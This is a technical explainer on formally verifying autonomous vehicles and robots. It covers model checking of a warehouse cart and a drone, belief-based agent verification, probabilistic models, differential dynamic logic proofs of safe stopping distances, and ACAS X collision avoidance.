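A probability bound can hide the same fault. Suppose a requirement says that, with probability at least 0.9, the cart always stops for a person who steps out. If people step out in only 5% of runs, a cart that never stops for anyone still meets the requirement, because nobody steps out in the other 95%. Mavridou and colleagues avoided this problem by placing FRET's probability field after the condition, so that the bound can apply to the response alone.

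Several checks expose vacuous proofs. To detect contradictory assumptions, one can ask a solver for a situation that satisfies all of them. If it finds one, the assumptions are consistent, but *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) stresses that this doesn't show that they hold in the deployed system. It also helps to inspect the situation the solver returns, since something is wrong if the only one it can find has an empty warehouse.

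Another check replaces the requirement with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it didn't depend on the requirement, probably because the assumptions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) added this check after a case involving a formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. Two of the statement's hypotheses contradicted each other, even though its translation back into ordinary mathematics had looked faithful.

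To detect antecedent failure, the tool checks whether "no order ever arrives" is true in the model. Commercial model checkers now include vacuity checks as a standard step, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026). But *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes reports that verifiers don't regard all the vacuities they find as problems. For example, a requirement about a lifting fork passes vacuously on a cart without one, and this doesn't need fixing.

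### Searching every layout for a drone mission

A solver can search over environments as well as runs. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues ask in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* whether a fixed drone mission succeeds for every layout of obstacles and no-fly zones within stated bounds.

The drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, at most one cell along each axis per step, and each move uses the same amount of battery. It heads for its destination along the grid axes, climbs one cell if an obstacle blocks the next cell, and steps sideways to avoid a no-fly zone. Obstacles are boxes standing on the ground, and no-fly zones are rectangles that apply at every height. The requirement is that the drone lands at its destination within K steps, without entering a forbidden cell, exceeding the altitude limit or running out of battery.

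The positions and sizes of the boxes and rectangles are unknowns. The solver, Z3, looks for values that make the mission fail:

∃θ, ∃X: Run(X, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X, θ)

Here θ is a layout, X is a flight of K steps, Run means that X follows the drone's rules in that layout, and Φ is the requirement. If Z3 finds a solution, it gives the engineers a layout and a flight that fails in it. If Z3 proves that no solution exists, the mission succeeds in every layout within the bounds.

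This covers far more cases than simulation could. One set of bounds in the study by Ul Ain and colleagues allows 25,947 versions of a single obstacle and 8,649 of a single no-fly zone, so two of each give about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations. They used one to four of each, with a limit of ten minutes per query and four hours per grid. Their "safe" bounds keep the obstacles and zones away from the drone's usual path, while their "risky" bounds put larger ones on or near it.

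| Grid (cells per side) | Queries with safe bounds | Longest (s) | Queries with risky bounds | Longest (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39,051 | 1.84 | not given | 0.44 |
| 50 | 18,089 | 4.62 | not given | 0.50 |
| 75 | 7,908 | 7.43 | 4,861 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 3,643 | 9.59 | 3,526 | 2.30 |
| 125 | 2,285 | 16.43 | 2,379 | 3.04 |

With the safe bounds, Z3 found no failing layouts, though at most one query per grid timed out. With the risky bounds, every query in the three larger grids produced a failing layout. The speed is more impressive than the answers. In one safe case on the 100-cell grid, all obstacles and zones have a y-coordinate of at least 38 and the drone never goes beyond 28, so a glance at the map would show that the drone avoids them. It would be more useful to know how close the obstacles can come before the mission fails.

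The results for the smallest grid may be vacuous. The published safe bounds place the near edge of each obstacle at an x-coordinate between 40 and 70, but that grid is only 25 cells wide, and the model requires obstacles to lie inside it. If Z3 used those bounds, it had no admissible layouts to search. The researchers may have scaled the bounds down for the small grid, but they don't give other values. Asking Z3 for one admissible layout would have settled this in a fraction of a second. It is also unclear what the thousands of queries were, since the study describes only 16 combinations of obstacle and zone counts for each grid and set of bounds, with one query per combination.

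The model leaves out speed, and its obstacles don't move. Its safety condition covers only the grid positions the drone visits, not the space between them. Ul Ain and colleagues chose these simplifications so that the mission rules could be checked before anyone commits to a particular aircraft. A proof in this model can support the choice of a route, but showing that a real drone can follow that route in wind would require another model.

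### Deriving the assumptions

Instead of guessing the bounds, engineers can work backwards from the requirement to the weakest assumption, the one that excludes no more than it must. For the cart, this takes a little algebra. If the cart may accelerate from 2 m/s when a pallet is at distance D, it covers 0.205 m before the next decision and then brakes from 2.1 m/s. It stops in time if the braking strength b satisfies

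b ≥ 2.1² / (2 (D − 0.205)).

For D = 2.41 m, this gives a required braking deceleration of 1 m/s². If the designers raise the threshold to 3 m, brakes that can decelerate at 0.79 m/s² are enough.

For a model with finitely many states, a tool can derive the weakest assumption automatically. It marks every state that breaks the requirement, then marks every state from which the system can reach a marked one without an outside event, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The weakest assumption forbids the outside events that lead into a marked state. In the warehouse, the tool would derive that nobody may put down a pallet within the moving cart's stopping distance.

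There may be no single best answer in the form the engineers want. With a threshold of 9.01 m, the cart is safe if its brakes deliver 1 m/s² and forklifts stay below 3 m/s. It is also safe if the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s² and forklifts stay below 2.2 m/s. Neither pair of conditions implies the other. *Towards a Proof-Theoretic Analysis of Incorrect/Incomplete Proofs* (2026) describes the same situation in logic, as well as cases where the preconditions form an endless chain, each weaker than the last.

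The weakest assumption can also be thousands of lines long, or depend on something the machine can't sense. Seshia and colleagues want assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently and a human operator can understand, even though this may mean accepting a stronger one. In 2017 they judged that extracting monitorable assumptions was feasible only in simple cases. No such calculation can reveal a variable that the model omits, such as oil.

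Simulation gives a rougher answer when the equations are too complicated to solve backwards. *A Requirements-Driven Platform for Validating Field Operations of Small Uncrewed Aerial Vehicles* (2023) describes flying a simulated drone in circles at 6, 9 and 13 m/s, in still air and in winds of 10 and 18 m/s, to find the conditions it can handle. This works for any drone that can be simulated, but it leaves the values between those tested unchecked.

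Learning from operational data estimates what the environment does, whereas the weakest assumption is what the environment must do for the proof to hold. Suppose the weakest braking in 200 test stops was 1.05 m/s², just above the required 1 m/s². If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next stop will be weaker than all 200 is 1 in 201, so a cart that brakes hundreds of times a day will probably have a weaker stop within days. The data also depend on how the cart behaved during collection. Forklift drivers who have learned to expect a slow cart may drive differently around a fast one, so a team that raises the cart's speed has to measure again.

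## Checking the decision-making software by model checking

The cart's decision logic is well suited to model checking because it chooses from a short list of actions based on a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the aisle ahead is blocked.

### The algorithm

Suppose the cart's controller has four modes. At each step it reads whether the aisle is clear or blocked and changes mode according to this table.

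| Mode | Next mode if the aisle is clear | Next mode if it is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Driving if an order has arrived, otherwise idle | The same |
| Driving | At the bay | Waiting |
| Waiting | Driving | Waiting |
| At the bay | Idle | Idle |

The requirement is that every order leads to a delivery, or G (order → F at_bay) in temporal logic. The proposition "order" is true while the cart is driving or waiting.

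A model checker first finds the reachable states. It starts from "idle", repeatedly adds every mode that can follow the ones it has found, and stops when there are no new ones to add. Here it reaches all four modes. To check that a bad state never occurs, the tool would only have to look for that state among these. But the delivery requirement is a liveness property, so only an infinite run can violate it.

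To look for such a run, the tool negates the requirement and turns the negation into a Büchi automaton, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite run and accepts it if the automaton can pass through a marked state infinitely often. For the delivery requirement, it needs only two states. It starts in "watching" and, whenever an order is open, may move to the marked state, "undelivered", which represents the guess that this order will never arrive. It can stay there only while the cart is away from the bay. If the cart reaches the bay, the guess was wrong and the automaton has no next step.

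The tool then runs the controller and the automaton side by side and searches the pairs of states they can reach together. The six reachable pairs are "watching" with each of the four modes, and "undelivered" with driving and with waiting. A loop through a pair that contains "undelivered" is a violation, since the cart could repeat it forever. Because there are finitely many pairs, any violating run must eventually repeat one that contains "undelivered", so if the tool finds no such loop, the requirement holds.

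In this model, the model checker finds a violating run in which somebody leaves a pallet in the aisle and the cart waits behind it forever. The engineer might then assume that the aisle always becomes clear again. The requirement still fails because of a different loop, in which the aisle clears, the cart sets off, somebody blocks the aisle again, and the cart goes back to waiting. In this run the aisle is clear infinitely often, but never for two steps in a row. If the engineer assumes that it is clear for two consecutive steps infinitely often, no violating run remains. Somebody who knows the warehouse has to judge whether that assumption is realistic. If it isn't, the controller needs another rule, such as trying a different aisle.

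### Too many states

Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states, so 30 variables give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. A tool that examines a million states per second would need 18 minutes for 30 variables, 13 days for 40, and 36 years for 50. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main limit on model checking.

One remedy is to store sets of states instead of single states. With 30 true/false variables, the formula "the aisle is blocked" stands for 537 million combinations. Symbolic model checkers compute with such formulas, usually in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram. Bounded model checkers use a logic solver to search for a counterexample of at most k steps. This is often fast, but it can miss longer counterexamples.

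The engineer can also make the model smaller, and many tools automatically drop variables that can't affect the requirement. If several programs run at the same time, a tool can skip orderings of their steps that don't affect the result.

The choice of model checker can determine whether a check finishes. In *Verifying autonomous decision making against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet tried five model checkers on the decision logic of a drone that inspects pylons. The logic selects from 17 actions using 16 variables, such as the battery level and the state of the radio link. These variables have 221,184 combinations of values. Without assumptions about the environment, any combination can follow any other, which makes about 49 billion possible steps.

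ProB, SPIN and TLC, which store states one by one, could not prove any of the four requirements within 20 minutes. NuSMV, which works symbolically, proved each one in less than 0.6 s. Alloy, a bounded checker, took about 1 to 4 s per requirement with a limit of 50 steps. Dinh and Holvoet caution against generalising from one drone, and another team might have written faster models for the slower tools. Still, the gap is large enough that a team whose model checker runs out of time should try a different kind of checker before simplifying the model.

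The researchers started without assumptions and added one whenever a counterexample showed it was needed. To prove that the drone always notifies its operator of problems such as a low battery, they had to assume that the radio link is never lost. An operator would want to know about that assumption, but would not learn of it from a statement that the drone "passed".

### Checking decisions instead of outcomes

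The assumptions about the drone concern a world that nobody can model completely. In *Verifying autonomous systems* (2013), Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose to address this by verifying what the software chooses, given the information it has, and leaving the physical results to other methods.

This approach requires a design in which a separate program, called a rational agent, makes the high-level decisions and passes them to a conventional control system, which handles speed and steering. The agent's memory contains entries that are metaphorically called beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is a statement that the program currently stores as true, such as "blocked". A goal is something the program is supposed to bring about, and an intention is a goal it is currently pursuing. The programmer writes rules that refer to these entries. For example, a rule for a cart might be that the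 agent sends the command to brake if it acquires the belief "blocked" while the cart is moving. Because the agent stores the reasons for each command explicitly, a requirement can refer to them.

The researchers write such agents in the Gwendolen language and check them with AJPF, an extension of NASA's Java PathFinder model checker. AJPF executes the agent program itself instead of a separate model of it. Wherever the next input could take several values, AJPF explores each in turn.

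Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, break the method into five steps:

1. Write the agent and list everything it can receive and send.
2. Model-check it in an environment that can supply any combination of inputs at any time.
3. Where other methods have established facts about the environment or the control system, add them as assumptions and derive stronger results.
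4. If the agent changes, redo the first step. If knowledge of the environment improves, revise only the third.
5. For several agents, check each one alone and combine the results by logical deduction.

The second step is simple for a small agent. *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Dennis with the same title as the 2013 article, gives the example of a robot with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. The robot can believe that there is an obstacle, a path, both or neither, which gives four cases. If the programmer has given the rules the wrong priorities, the robot drives on when it believes there is both an obstacle and a path. According to Dennis, the method typically finds errors in handling several events at once.

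A search-and-rescue robot illustrates the third step. AJPF can prove that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. The robot may be wrong, because its sensors can miss somebody under rubble. Assuming that the sensors detect everybody and the motors work, the robot will either find the person or leave an area that really is empty.

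The central safety requirement is that the agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe. In the notation of Fisher, Dennis and Webster, this is

B(φ ⇒ F bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

where B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that φ eventually leads to something bad, it doesn't intend φ.

This result does not depend on a model of the physical world. It holds in any environment, whatever the sensors report, as long as the list of possible inputs is complete. However, it does not guarantee that the software's beliefs are true. They may be false if, for example, the cart's scanner misses a pallet.

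Fisher, Dennis and Webster argue that this is as much as one can reasonably guarantee, since no model of the real world is perfect. They compare the agent to a human pilot. When certifying an aircraft, regulators normally assume that a properly informed pilot will try to keep it safe and don't examine the pilot's intentions any further, but they can examine an agent's intentions. The researchers also want to separate accidents from deliberate harm, which they consider more serious.

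The comparison with a pilot is weaker than it looks, because a pilot who can't see the runway knows that something is wrong, while a program can have only the beliefs its programmers provided for. A cart that has no beliefs about people would therefore pass a check that it never knowingly hits a person, even if it could hit one.

Dennis and colleagues replace the requirement G ¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens") with G B ¬bad ("the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening"). They paraphrase the new requirement as the agent never believing that something bad happens, but that would be G ¬B bad, which is weaker. The two differ when the agent has no information. If the scanner fails, the cart's memory may contain neither "clear" nor "blocked". The cart then satisfies the weaker condition and can keep driving. A safer rule would let it accelerate only while it believes "clear".

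Checking all combinations of beliefs also takes a lot of computation. Dennis describes a cruise control that can receive four facts: that accelerating is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is braking and that the driver is accelerating. With every combination allowed, one proof took 4,906 states and 32 minutes. Dennis then assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once, which reduced the proof to 1,677 states and 8 minutes.

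The smaller search can miss errors. The original program could override a driver who accelerated dangerously. After the researchers removed that feature, the program still met the requirement under the two assumptions, but no longer met it in general. The smaller search could not detect this failure because it left out the situations in which the feature was needed.

### An unmanned aircraft

The best worked-out application is more than ten years old, with published tool output dating from September 2012. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked an agent that flies a simulated aircraft from one airport's ramp to another's. They list 23 properties, drawn mostly from Britain's Rules of the Air and from interviews with experts about what a competent pilot would do.

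The first three properties have the same formula, which requires that whenever the agent believes there is an intruder on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered the "emergency avoid" phase of flight. One of the three rules behind the formula requires an aircraft to turn right when it meets another head-on, but the formula leaves out the turn because a separate route planner is supposed to handle it. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent that reacted after the collision would still satisfy it. All the proofs assume that the sensors are accurate, that the planner returns suitable routes and that the flight control system follows them.

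The most useful result came from a failed check of the property that the agent eventually deletes each belief about the fuel level, so that it never holds an old figure alongside a new one. In less than six minutes, AJPF found a run that violated this property. The agent requested the fuel level at three points in a mission but deleted the answer at only two of them. With two fuel figures in memory, it might have approved a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. The simulated flights had never exposed the fault because the aircraft always took off with plenty of fuel. After the programmers added the missing deletion, the property passed. The successful check covered 365 states and took almost two hours, which shows how slow model checking can be when it executes a real program instead of a simplified model.

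Beliefs alone could not express the rule that an aircraft must stay at least 500 feet from others, so Webster and colleagues built an environment model with the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. In the model, an intruder flew straight at the unmanned aircraft, and the tool tried 1,001 values, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, for the range at which the sensor detects the intruder. The unmanned aircraft stayed at least 500 feet away in every case.

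The team compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the simulator, partly because the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly. A realistic turn rate of 0.83° per second reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, which was still 109 feet more than the simulator's. The model was therefore not a sound abstraction of the simulated flight, and the rule still held because the margin was large. Since only the sensor range varied, this part of the study is closer to 1,001 careful simulations than to a proof about all encounters.

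A more detailed environment model can exercise less of the agent program. If the modelled intruder never comes close enough to trigger an alert, the model checker never explores the agent's response to one. A simpler model that represents the alert as a single bit covers the cases with and without an alert. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several environment models with different amounts of detail.

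### A robot in a home

At the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a domestic robot called the Care-O-bot followed 31 default rules for when to fetch things, answer the doorbell or remind somebody to take medicine. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) translated these rules into Brahms, a language for modelling people and machines that work together, and then into the input language of the model checker SPIN.

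They proved four requirements, including that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen if the person tells it to. They then repeated the proofs with three more models of the person, based on the sensor records of somebody who had lived in the house for more than four days. For the kitchen requirement, the computing resources needed for the proof grew as follows:

| Model of the person | States | Time (s) |
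|---|---|---|
| Six possible actions, in any order | 302,160 | 9.9 |
| Exact replay of 21 hours of records | 114,501 | 8.4 |
| 26 possible actions, in any order | 1,122,836 | 107 |
| Overlapping activities, such as sitting, eating and taking medicine | 4,470,619 | 872 |

All four models, including the one used for the last proof, leave out something important. In *The fridge door is open*, Dixon, Webster and colleagues modelled the same rules by hand for NuSMV. They let the sensors take any value at any time, so the doorbell could ring while the fridge was open. They also included the robot's priorities, which let an urgent task precede or interrupt another. This model had only 130,593 reachable states, and each check took 6 to 13 s. But none of the requirements that the team had proved in a preliminary Brahms study still held. If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, a more urgent task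 may come first, and the robot may never get there.

The smaller model is more informative because it contains the situations in which rules compete. The number of states reflects how much work the tool did, but has little to do with how much of the world the model covers.

Some of the new counterexamples may be false alarms, such as a run in which the doorbell never stops ringing. Others deserve attention. For example, the published rules for the fridge warning also cancel the goal of going to the sofa, which suggests that an open fridge could make the robot drop an order to go there instead of carrying it out later. Dixon and colleagues proved, however, that once the fridge warning has been scheduled, the robot delivers it, because nothing can interrupt that task.

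Farrell and colleagues report that later researchers on the Care-O-bot added checks for user-defined behaviours, but they still list changing home environments among the open problems. Researchers have also applied the belief-based method in more dangerous places. *Safe-ROS* (2025) uses AJPF to check an agent that serves as the safety function of a ground robot. Farrell and colleagues describe a nuclear inspection robot whose intelligent safety system runs in parallel with the control system and must be physically separate from it. An agent with such a narrow task is easier to check than one that runs a whole mission. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also recommends agents of this kind, because AJPF can verify them.

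### Environments with probabilities

The cart model at the start of this section fails its delivery requirement because of runs that may be extremely unlikely. If the engineers know how often people block the aisle, they can compute the probability of a delivery instead.

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability on every step, where the probabilities depend only on the current state. Suppose the driving cart finds the aisle clear with probability 0.9 and otherwise has to wait. At each step of waiting, the aisle clears with probability 0.5, stays blocked with probability 0.45, and with probability 0.05 the battery gets too low and the cart abandons the order. Let d be the probability of an eventual delivery when the cart is driving, and w the same probability when it is waiting. Then

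d = 0.9 + 0.1w and w = 0.5d + 0.45w.

The solution is d = 0.99 and w = 0.9. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM sets up and solves equations like these for models with many more states and compares the answer with the required threshold.

Often some choices have no known probability. A Markov decision process models them as several actions available in a state, each with its own probabilities. Suppose the waiting cart can also take a detour, which leads to a delivery with probability 0.95 and otherwise ends in an abandoned order. A rule for choosing between the actions is called a strategy. The driving cart's chance of delivering is 0.99 if it always waits when blocked and 0.995 if it always takes the detour. PRISM can compute the lowest and highest values over all strategies. If somebody else makes the choice, such as a forklift driver, a guarantee should use the lowest value. The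 highest is useful if the designers can program the choice.

Designers can also use the lowest value to leave decisions open. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) explains that if the worst allowed choices meet the threshold, so does every strategy made up of allowed choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes robots whose control software repeats such calculations during operation as the map of the environment changes, weighing battery life against other aims.

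*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses a Markov chain to model a robot that measures radiation at four waypoints. Each step uses some battery power, takes the robot into a forbidden zone with probability p_err, and produces a random radiation reading. A second part of the model switches between three operating modes and limits the robot's speed according to the radiation. The researchers check the software's logic and timing separately, with tools that do not model probabilities.

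The parameter p_err strongly affects the result. If it is 1% at each of the four steps, the robot has a 3.9% chance of entering a forbidden zone during the mission. This calculation treats errors at the four steps as independent. If a badly calibrated position sensor causes the errors, a robot that makes one error will probably make another.

### Sampling instead of solving

When a model is too large to solve, a tool can use statistical model checking, which simulates the model many times and counts how often the requirement holds. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many states the model has. The tool only needs to simulate the model, so the model can include complicated motion or human behaviour. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) mentions an earlier application to transport robots in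 an industrial plant, which are similar to the cart.

Simulation only estimates a probability, and rare events need far more runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of a collision is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a collision. Before the runs start, someone must also choose a strategy for every decision the model leaves open, because a simulation can't sample a decision that has no probabilities assigned to it. If the simulated strategies don't include the worst one, the estimate of the worst-case risk will be too low.

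### When errors are not independent

Neither solving nor sampling can correct a wrong probability model. Suppose the cart's person detector examines ten frames per second and misses a person in 1% of them. Ten misses in a row could be fatal, because a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 2 m in that time. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is low enough to ignore.

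Suppose instead that the detector always misses one person in 1,000, perhaps because of unusual clothing, and misses everyone else in about 0.9% of frames. The average miss rate is still 1%, but the probability of ten misses in a row is now about 10⁻³, because the detector misses that one person every time. Both models match the measured error rate, but their probabilities of ten misses in a row differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

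PRISM would calculate either figure correctly from the model it was given. The engineers have to find out which model fits, and they can't do that from the average miss rate. They can instead measure how often the detector, having missed a person in one frame, misses the same person in the next. This happens 1% of the time if misses are independent and about 11% of the time in the other model. A few thousand recorded misses would easily distinguish the two models, provided that the recordings include enough different people. The engineers can then add a hidden variable to the Markov chain that records whether a person is hard to detect and keeps its value for the whole encounter.

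## Proving that the motion of a vehicle or robot is safe

A model checker can search the cart's decisions because there are only a few, but the cart's position and speed change continuously. Like any hybrid system, the cart passes through infinitely many states between decisions, so no tool can list them all.

Rounding doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model records position to the nearest centimetre and updates it every 0.1 s. A cart moving at 4 cm/s travels 4 mm per update, which rounds to zero, so the modelled cart stays still even if the real one hits a pallet. A sound model would have to let the cart either stay in its cell or move to the next one at each update. But that would also let the cart advance a centimetre every time, at 10 cm/s instead of 4, and the tool would report collisions that can't happen.

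Two methods deal with the motion directly. Theorem proving shows that a condition holds at every instant, and reachability analysis computes a set that contains every reachable state.

### The cart as a hybrid program

Differential dynamic logic describes a hybrid system as a short program that can contain differential equations. For the cart, the program is

((a := −b ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T})*

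where x is the position, v the speed, a the current acceleration, A the maximum acceleration, b the guaranteed braking and T the longest time between decisions.

The sign ∪ means that either option may happen, and "?safe" rules out the second option unless the condition "safe" is true. So the cart may always brake, but may accelerate only when that is safe. The part in braces is the motion, in which x changes at rate v and v at rate a. The condition v ≥ 0 prevents a braking cart from rolling backwards, and t ≤ T forces a new decision after at most T seconds. The star repeats everything any number of times. (The program leaves out holding the current speed, which would be safe under the same condition because the cart then covers less ground.)

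The logic has two operators for statements about such programs. If α is a program, [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one. Platzer's *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* gives [α]φ as the typical form of a safety theorem. For the cart, the theorem is that if the cart starts with enough room to stop, then [cart] gap > 0. A run may end at any instant, including between two decisions, so the theorem rules out contact at every moment.

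### Deriving the safe distance

The proof needs an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout. Let g be the gap to the pallet. Braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the natural candidate is g > v²/(2b). This implies g > 0, because v²/(2b) is never negative. The remaining step is to show that both of the cart's options preserve this condition.

The margin is the gap minus the braking distance, g − v²/(2b). While the cart brakes at b, the gap and the braking distance both shrink at rate v, so the margin stays constant. If the cart brakes harder than b, the margin grows.

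While the cart accelerates, the gap shrinks at rate v and the braking distance grows at rate vA/b. The margin therefore shrinks at rate (A/b + 1)v. Before the next decision the cart covers up to AT²/2 + Tv, so the margin shrinks by up to (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv). The cart may accelerate if the margin is larger than that, which gives the condition "safe":

g > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

Mitsch and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for stationary obstacles. With v = 2 m/s, A = b = 1 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the distance is 2 + 2 × 0.205 = 2.41 m. Designers can also use the formula to compare options. Halving the decision interval would reduce the distance to 2.20 m, while doubling the braking deceleration would reduce it to 1.31 m.

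The argument used only rates of change, without solving the equations of motion. Avoiding the solutions matters more when a robot drives along a curve, because they then contain sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every statement about those. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot stays within a square around its previous position, and that the square grows no faster than the robot could drive. The square is slightly larger than necessary, so a pallet diagonally ahead of the cart may have to be 3.41 m away, although 2.41 m would be enough.

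The researchers supplied the invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic by hand, and the theorem prover KeYmaera completed 85% of the proof steps automatically. Its successor, KeYmaera X, passes the remaining arithmetic to other programs, such as Z3 or Mathematica, and accepts their answers without checking them. A bug in one of those programs could therefore make a false theorem look proved.

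A barrier certificate is an invariant in the form of a function. The function is negative in every starting state and zero or positive in every unsafe state, and it never increases as the system moves. The system therefore can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For the braking cart, v²/(2b) − g is such a function. Software can often find barrier certificates by choosing a general form, such as a polynomial of degree four, and searching for coefficients that meet these conditions.

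### The same cart on a wet floor

Suppose the floor is wet in places, and the brakes slow the cart at only 0.7 m/s² there. The formula now requires about 3.36 m, but the cart's software still uses 2.41 m. With a pallet just over 2.41 m ahead, the cart accelerates on a dry patch for 0.1 s and reaches 2.1 m/s. It then has 2.2 m left and needs 3.15 m to stop on the wet floor, so it hits the pallet at about 1.15 m/s.

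As with the oil spill, the proof is still correct. It holds for every positive value of b, but the engineers chose a value higher than the cart could achieve on the wet floor. They could set b to 0.7 m/s² permanently, but then the cart would keep 39% more distance even when the floor is dry. They could also keep the 2.41 m threshold and limit the cart to 1.67 m/s when the floor is wet, but then the cart would need a signal that the floor is wet.

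Mitsch and colleagues prove a separate version for robots whose motors and brakes deliver only part of what the software commands. The fraction delivered can change at every decision but never falls below a known minimum. The worst case is full acceleration followed by the weakest braking, as on the patchy floor. With a minimum of 0.7, this version also gives 3.36 m for the cart.

### Ground robots among moving obstacles

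A moving obstacle can approach while the robot brakes, so the robot needs a larger gap than it would for a stationary one. How much larger depends on the definition of safety. Mitsch and colleagues prove safety under four definitions. The table shows these definitions applied to the cart and a forklift with a top speed of 3 m/s.

| Notion | What the robot guarantees | What the proof assumes about obstacles | Gap the cart needs |
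|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They don't move | 2.41 m |
| Passive safety | It never touches an obstacle while moving | A top speed | 9.01 m |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop | A top speed, a minimum braking strength (here 2 m/s²) and a maximum reaction time (here 1 s) | 14.26 m |
| Passive orientation safety | It avoids the obstacles it can see, and can stop within the area it sees | A top speed, and that obstacles outside its view don't run into it | 9.01 m from visible obstacles, and 2.41 m of visible path |

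Stating passive friendly safety requires both operators of the logic, because for every run of the robot, at least one run of the obstacle must avoid a collision. If the obstacle is a forklift and its driver doesn't brake, the theorem still holds, and the driver is responsible for the collision.

All of these proofs allow an obstacle to change direction at any time, as long as it does not exceed its top speed, and none relies on predicting where it will go. A suitable top speed is easier to find for a forklift than for a person.

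This caution means driving slowly. Mitsch and colleagues calculate how fast a robot can pass through a door with 0.25 m of clearance if it accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s. It can drive at 0.61 m/s if obstacles are stationary, but only at 0.12 m/s if they may move at up to 1 m/s. A second robot has stronger brakes but decides only every 0.1 s, and it can't go through the door at all if obstacles may move at 2 m/s.

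Measurement errors also have a simple effect on the formulas. The robot adds the largest possible position error to the distance, as with the cart's laser scanner. If it knows its speed to within 0.1 m/s, it uses the highest speed consistent with the measurement. The researchers prove both versions.

A proof doesn't prevent mistakes in copying its results. For a robot driving at 1 m/s among obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, the paper lists a safe distance of 0.61 m, which is its figure for stationary obstacles. The proved formula gives 1.70 m. The paper's summary of its formulas also squares a factor that the verified model for weak brakes does not square. For the cart on the wet floor, this error would give 4.07 m instead of 3.36 m, which is safe but longer than necessary. Engineers can avoid such errors by taking the conditions from the file that the theorem prover checked. KeYmaera X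 can also generate a runtime monitor from a proved model, which avoids copying by hand.

Most of the paper's liveness proofs show only that the robot can reach its goal, but one shows that, on a straight path without obstacles, it always does so before a deadline. Suppose the cart starts from rest 20 m from the loading bay and approaches at 1 m/s. It needs 1 s to reach that speed, 20 s to drive to the bay, 1 s to stop and 0.1 s to react to the order, so any deadline longer than 22.1 s is enough. The bay must be more than 0.6 m long, or the cart might drive past it.

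### The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the development team to analyse a development version called run 13 in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

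ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores. An optimisation program computed the scores from a Markov decision process, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. The table covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice, far too many for a theorem prover to handle as part of a model. The researchers therefore worked out a simple geometric condition for safe advice, proved that advice meeting it prevents collisions, and compared the condition with the table.

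They count it as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed and doesn't react.
- The aircraft with ACAS X doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to follow new advice within 5 s, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, and continues until the advice changes. If the advice strengthens an earlier instruction, the limits are 3 s and a third of gravity.
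- ACAS X knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.

Suppose an aircraft is in level flight and the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Once the pilot reacts, the aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity and reaches that rate in 3.1 s, having gained 39 feet. By 5.6 s after the reaction, it has gained 100 feet. An intruder approaching at the same height at 800 feet per second must therefore be at least 4,900 feet away when the pilot reacts. A pilot who climbs harder will be higher, so this one flight path covers every response that follows the advice.

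Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that if every piece of advice satisfies the condition, no collision occurs, however often the advice changes. They wrote the condition in two forms and proved them equivalent. One refers to all future times and is easier to use in a proof. The other is a list of inequalities, which a computer can quickly check for billions of table entries. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same theorem as a case study in transferring a safety proof from one formulation to another.

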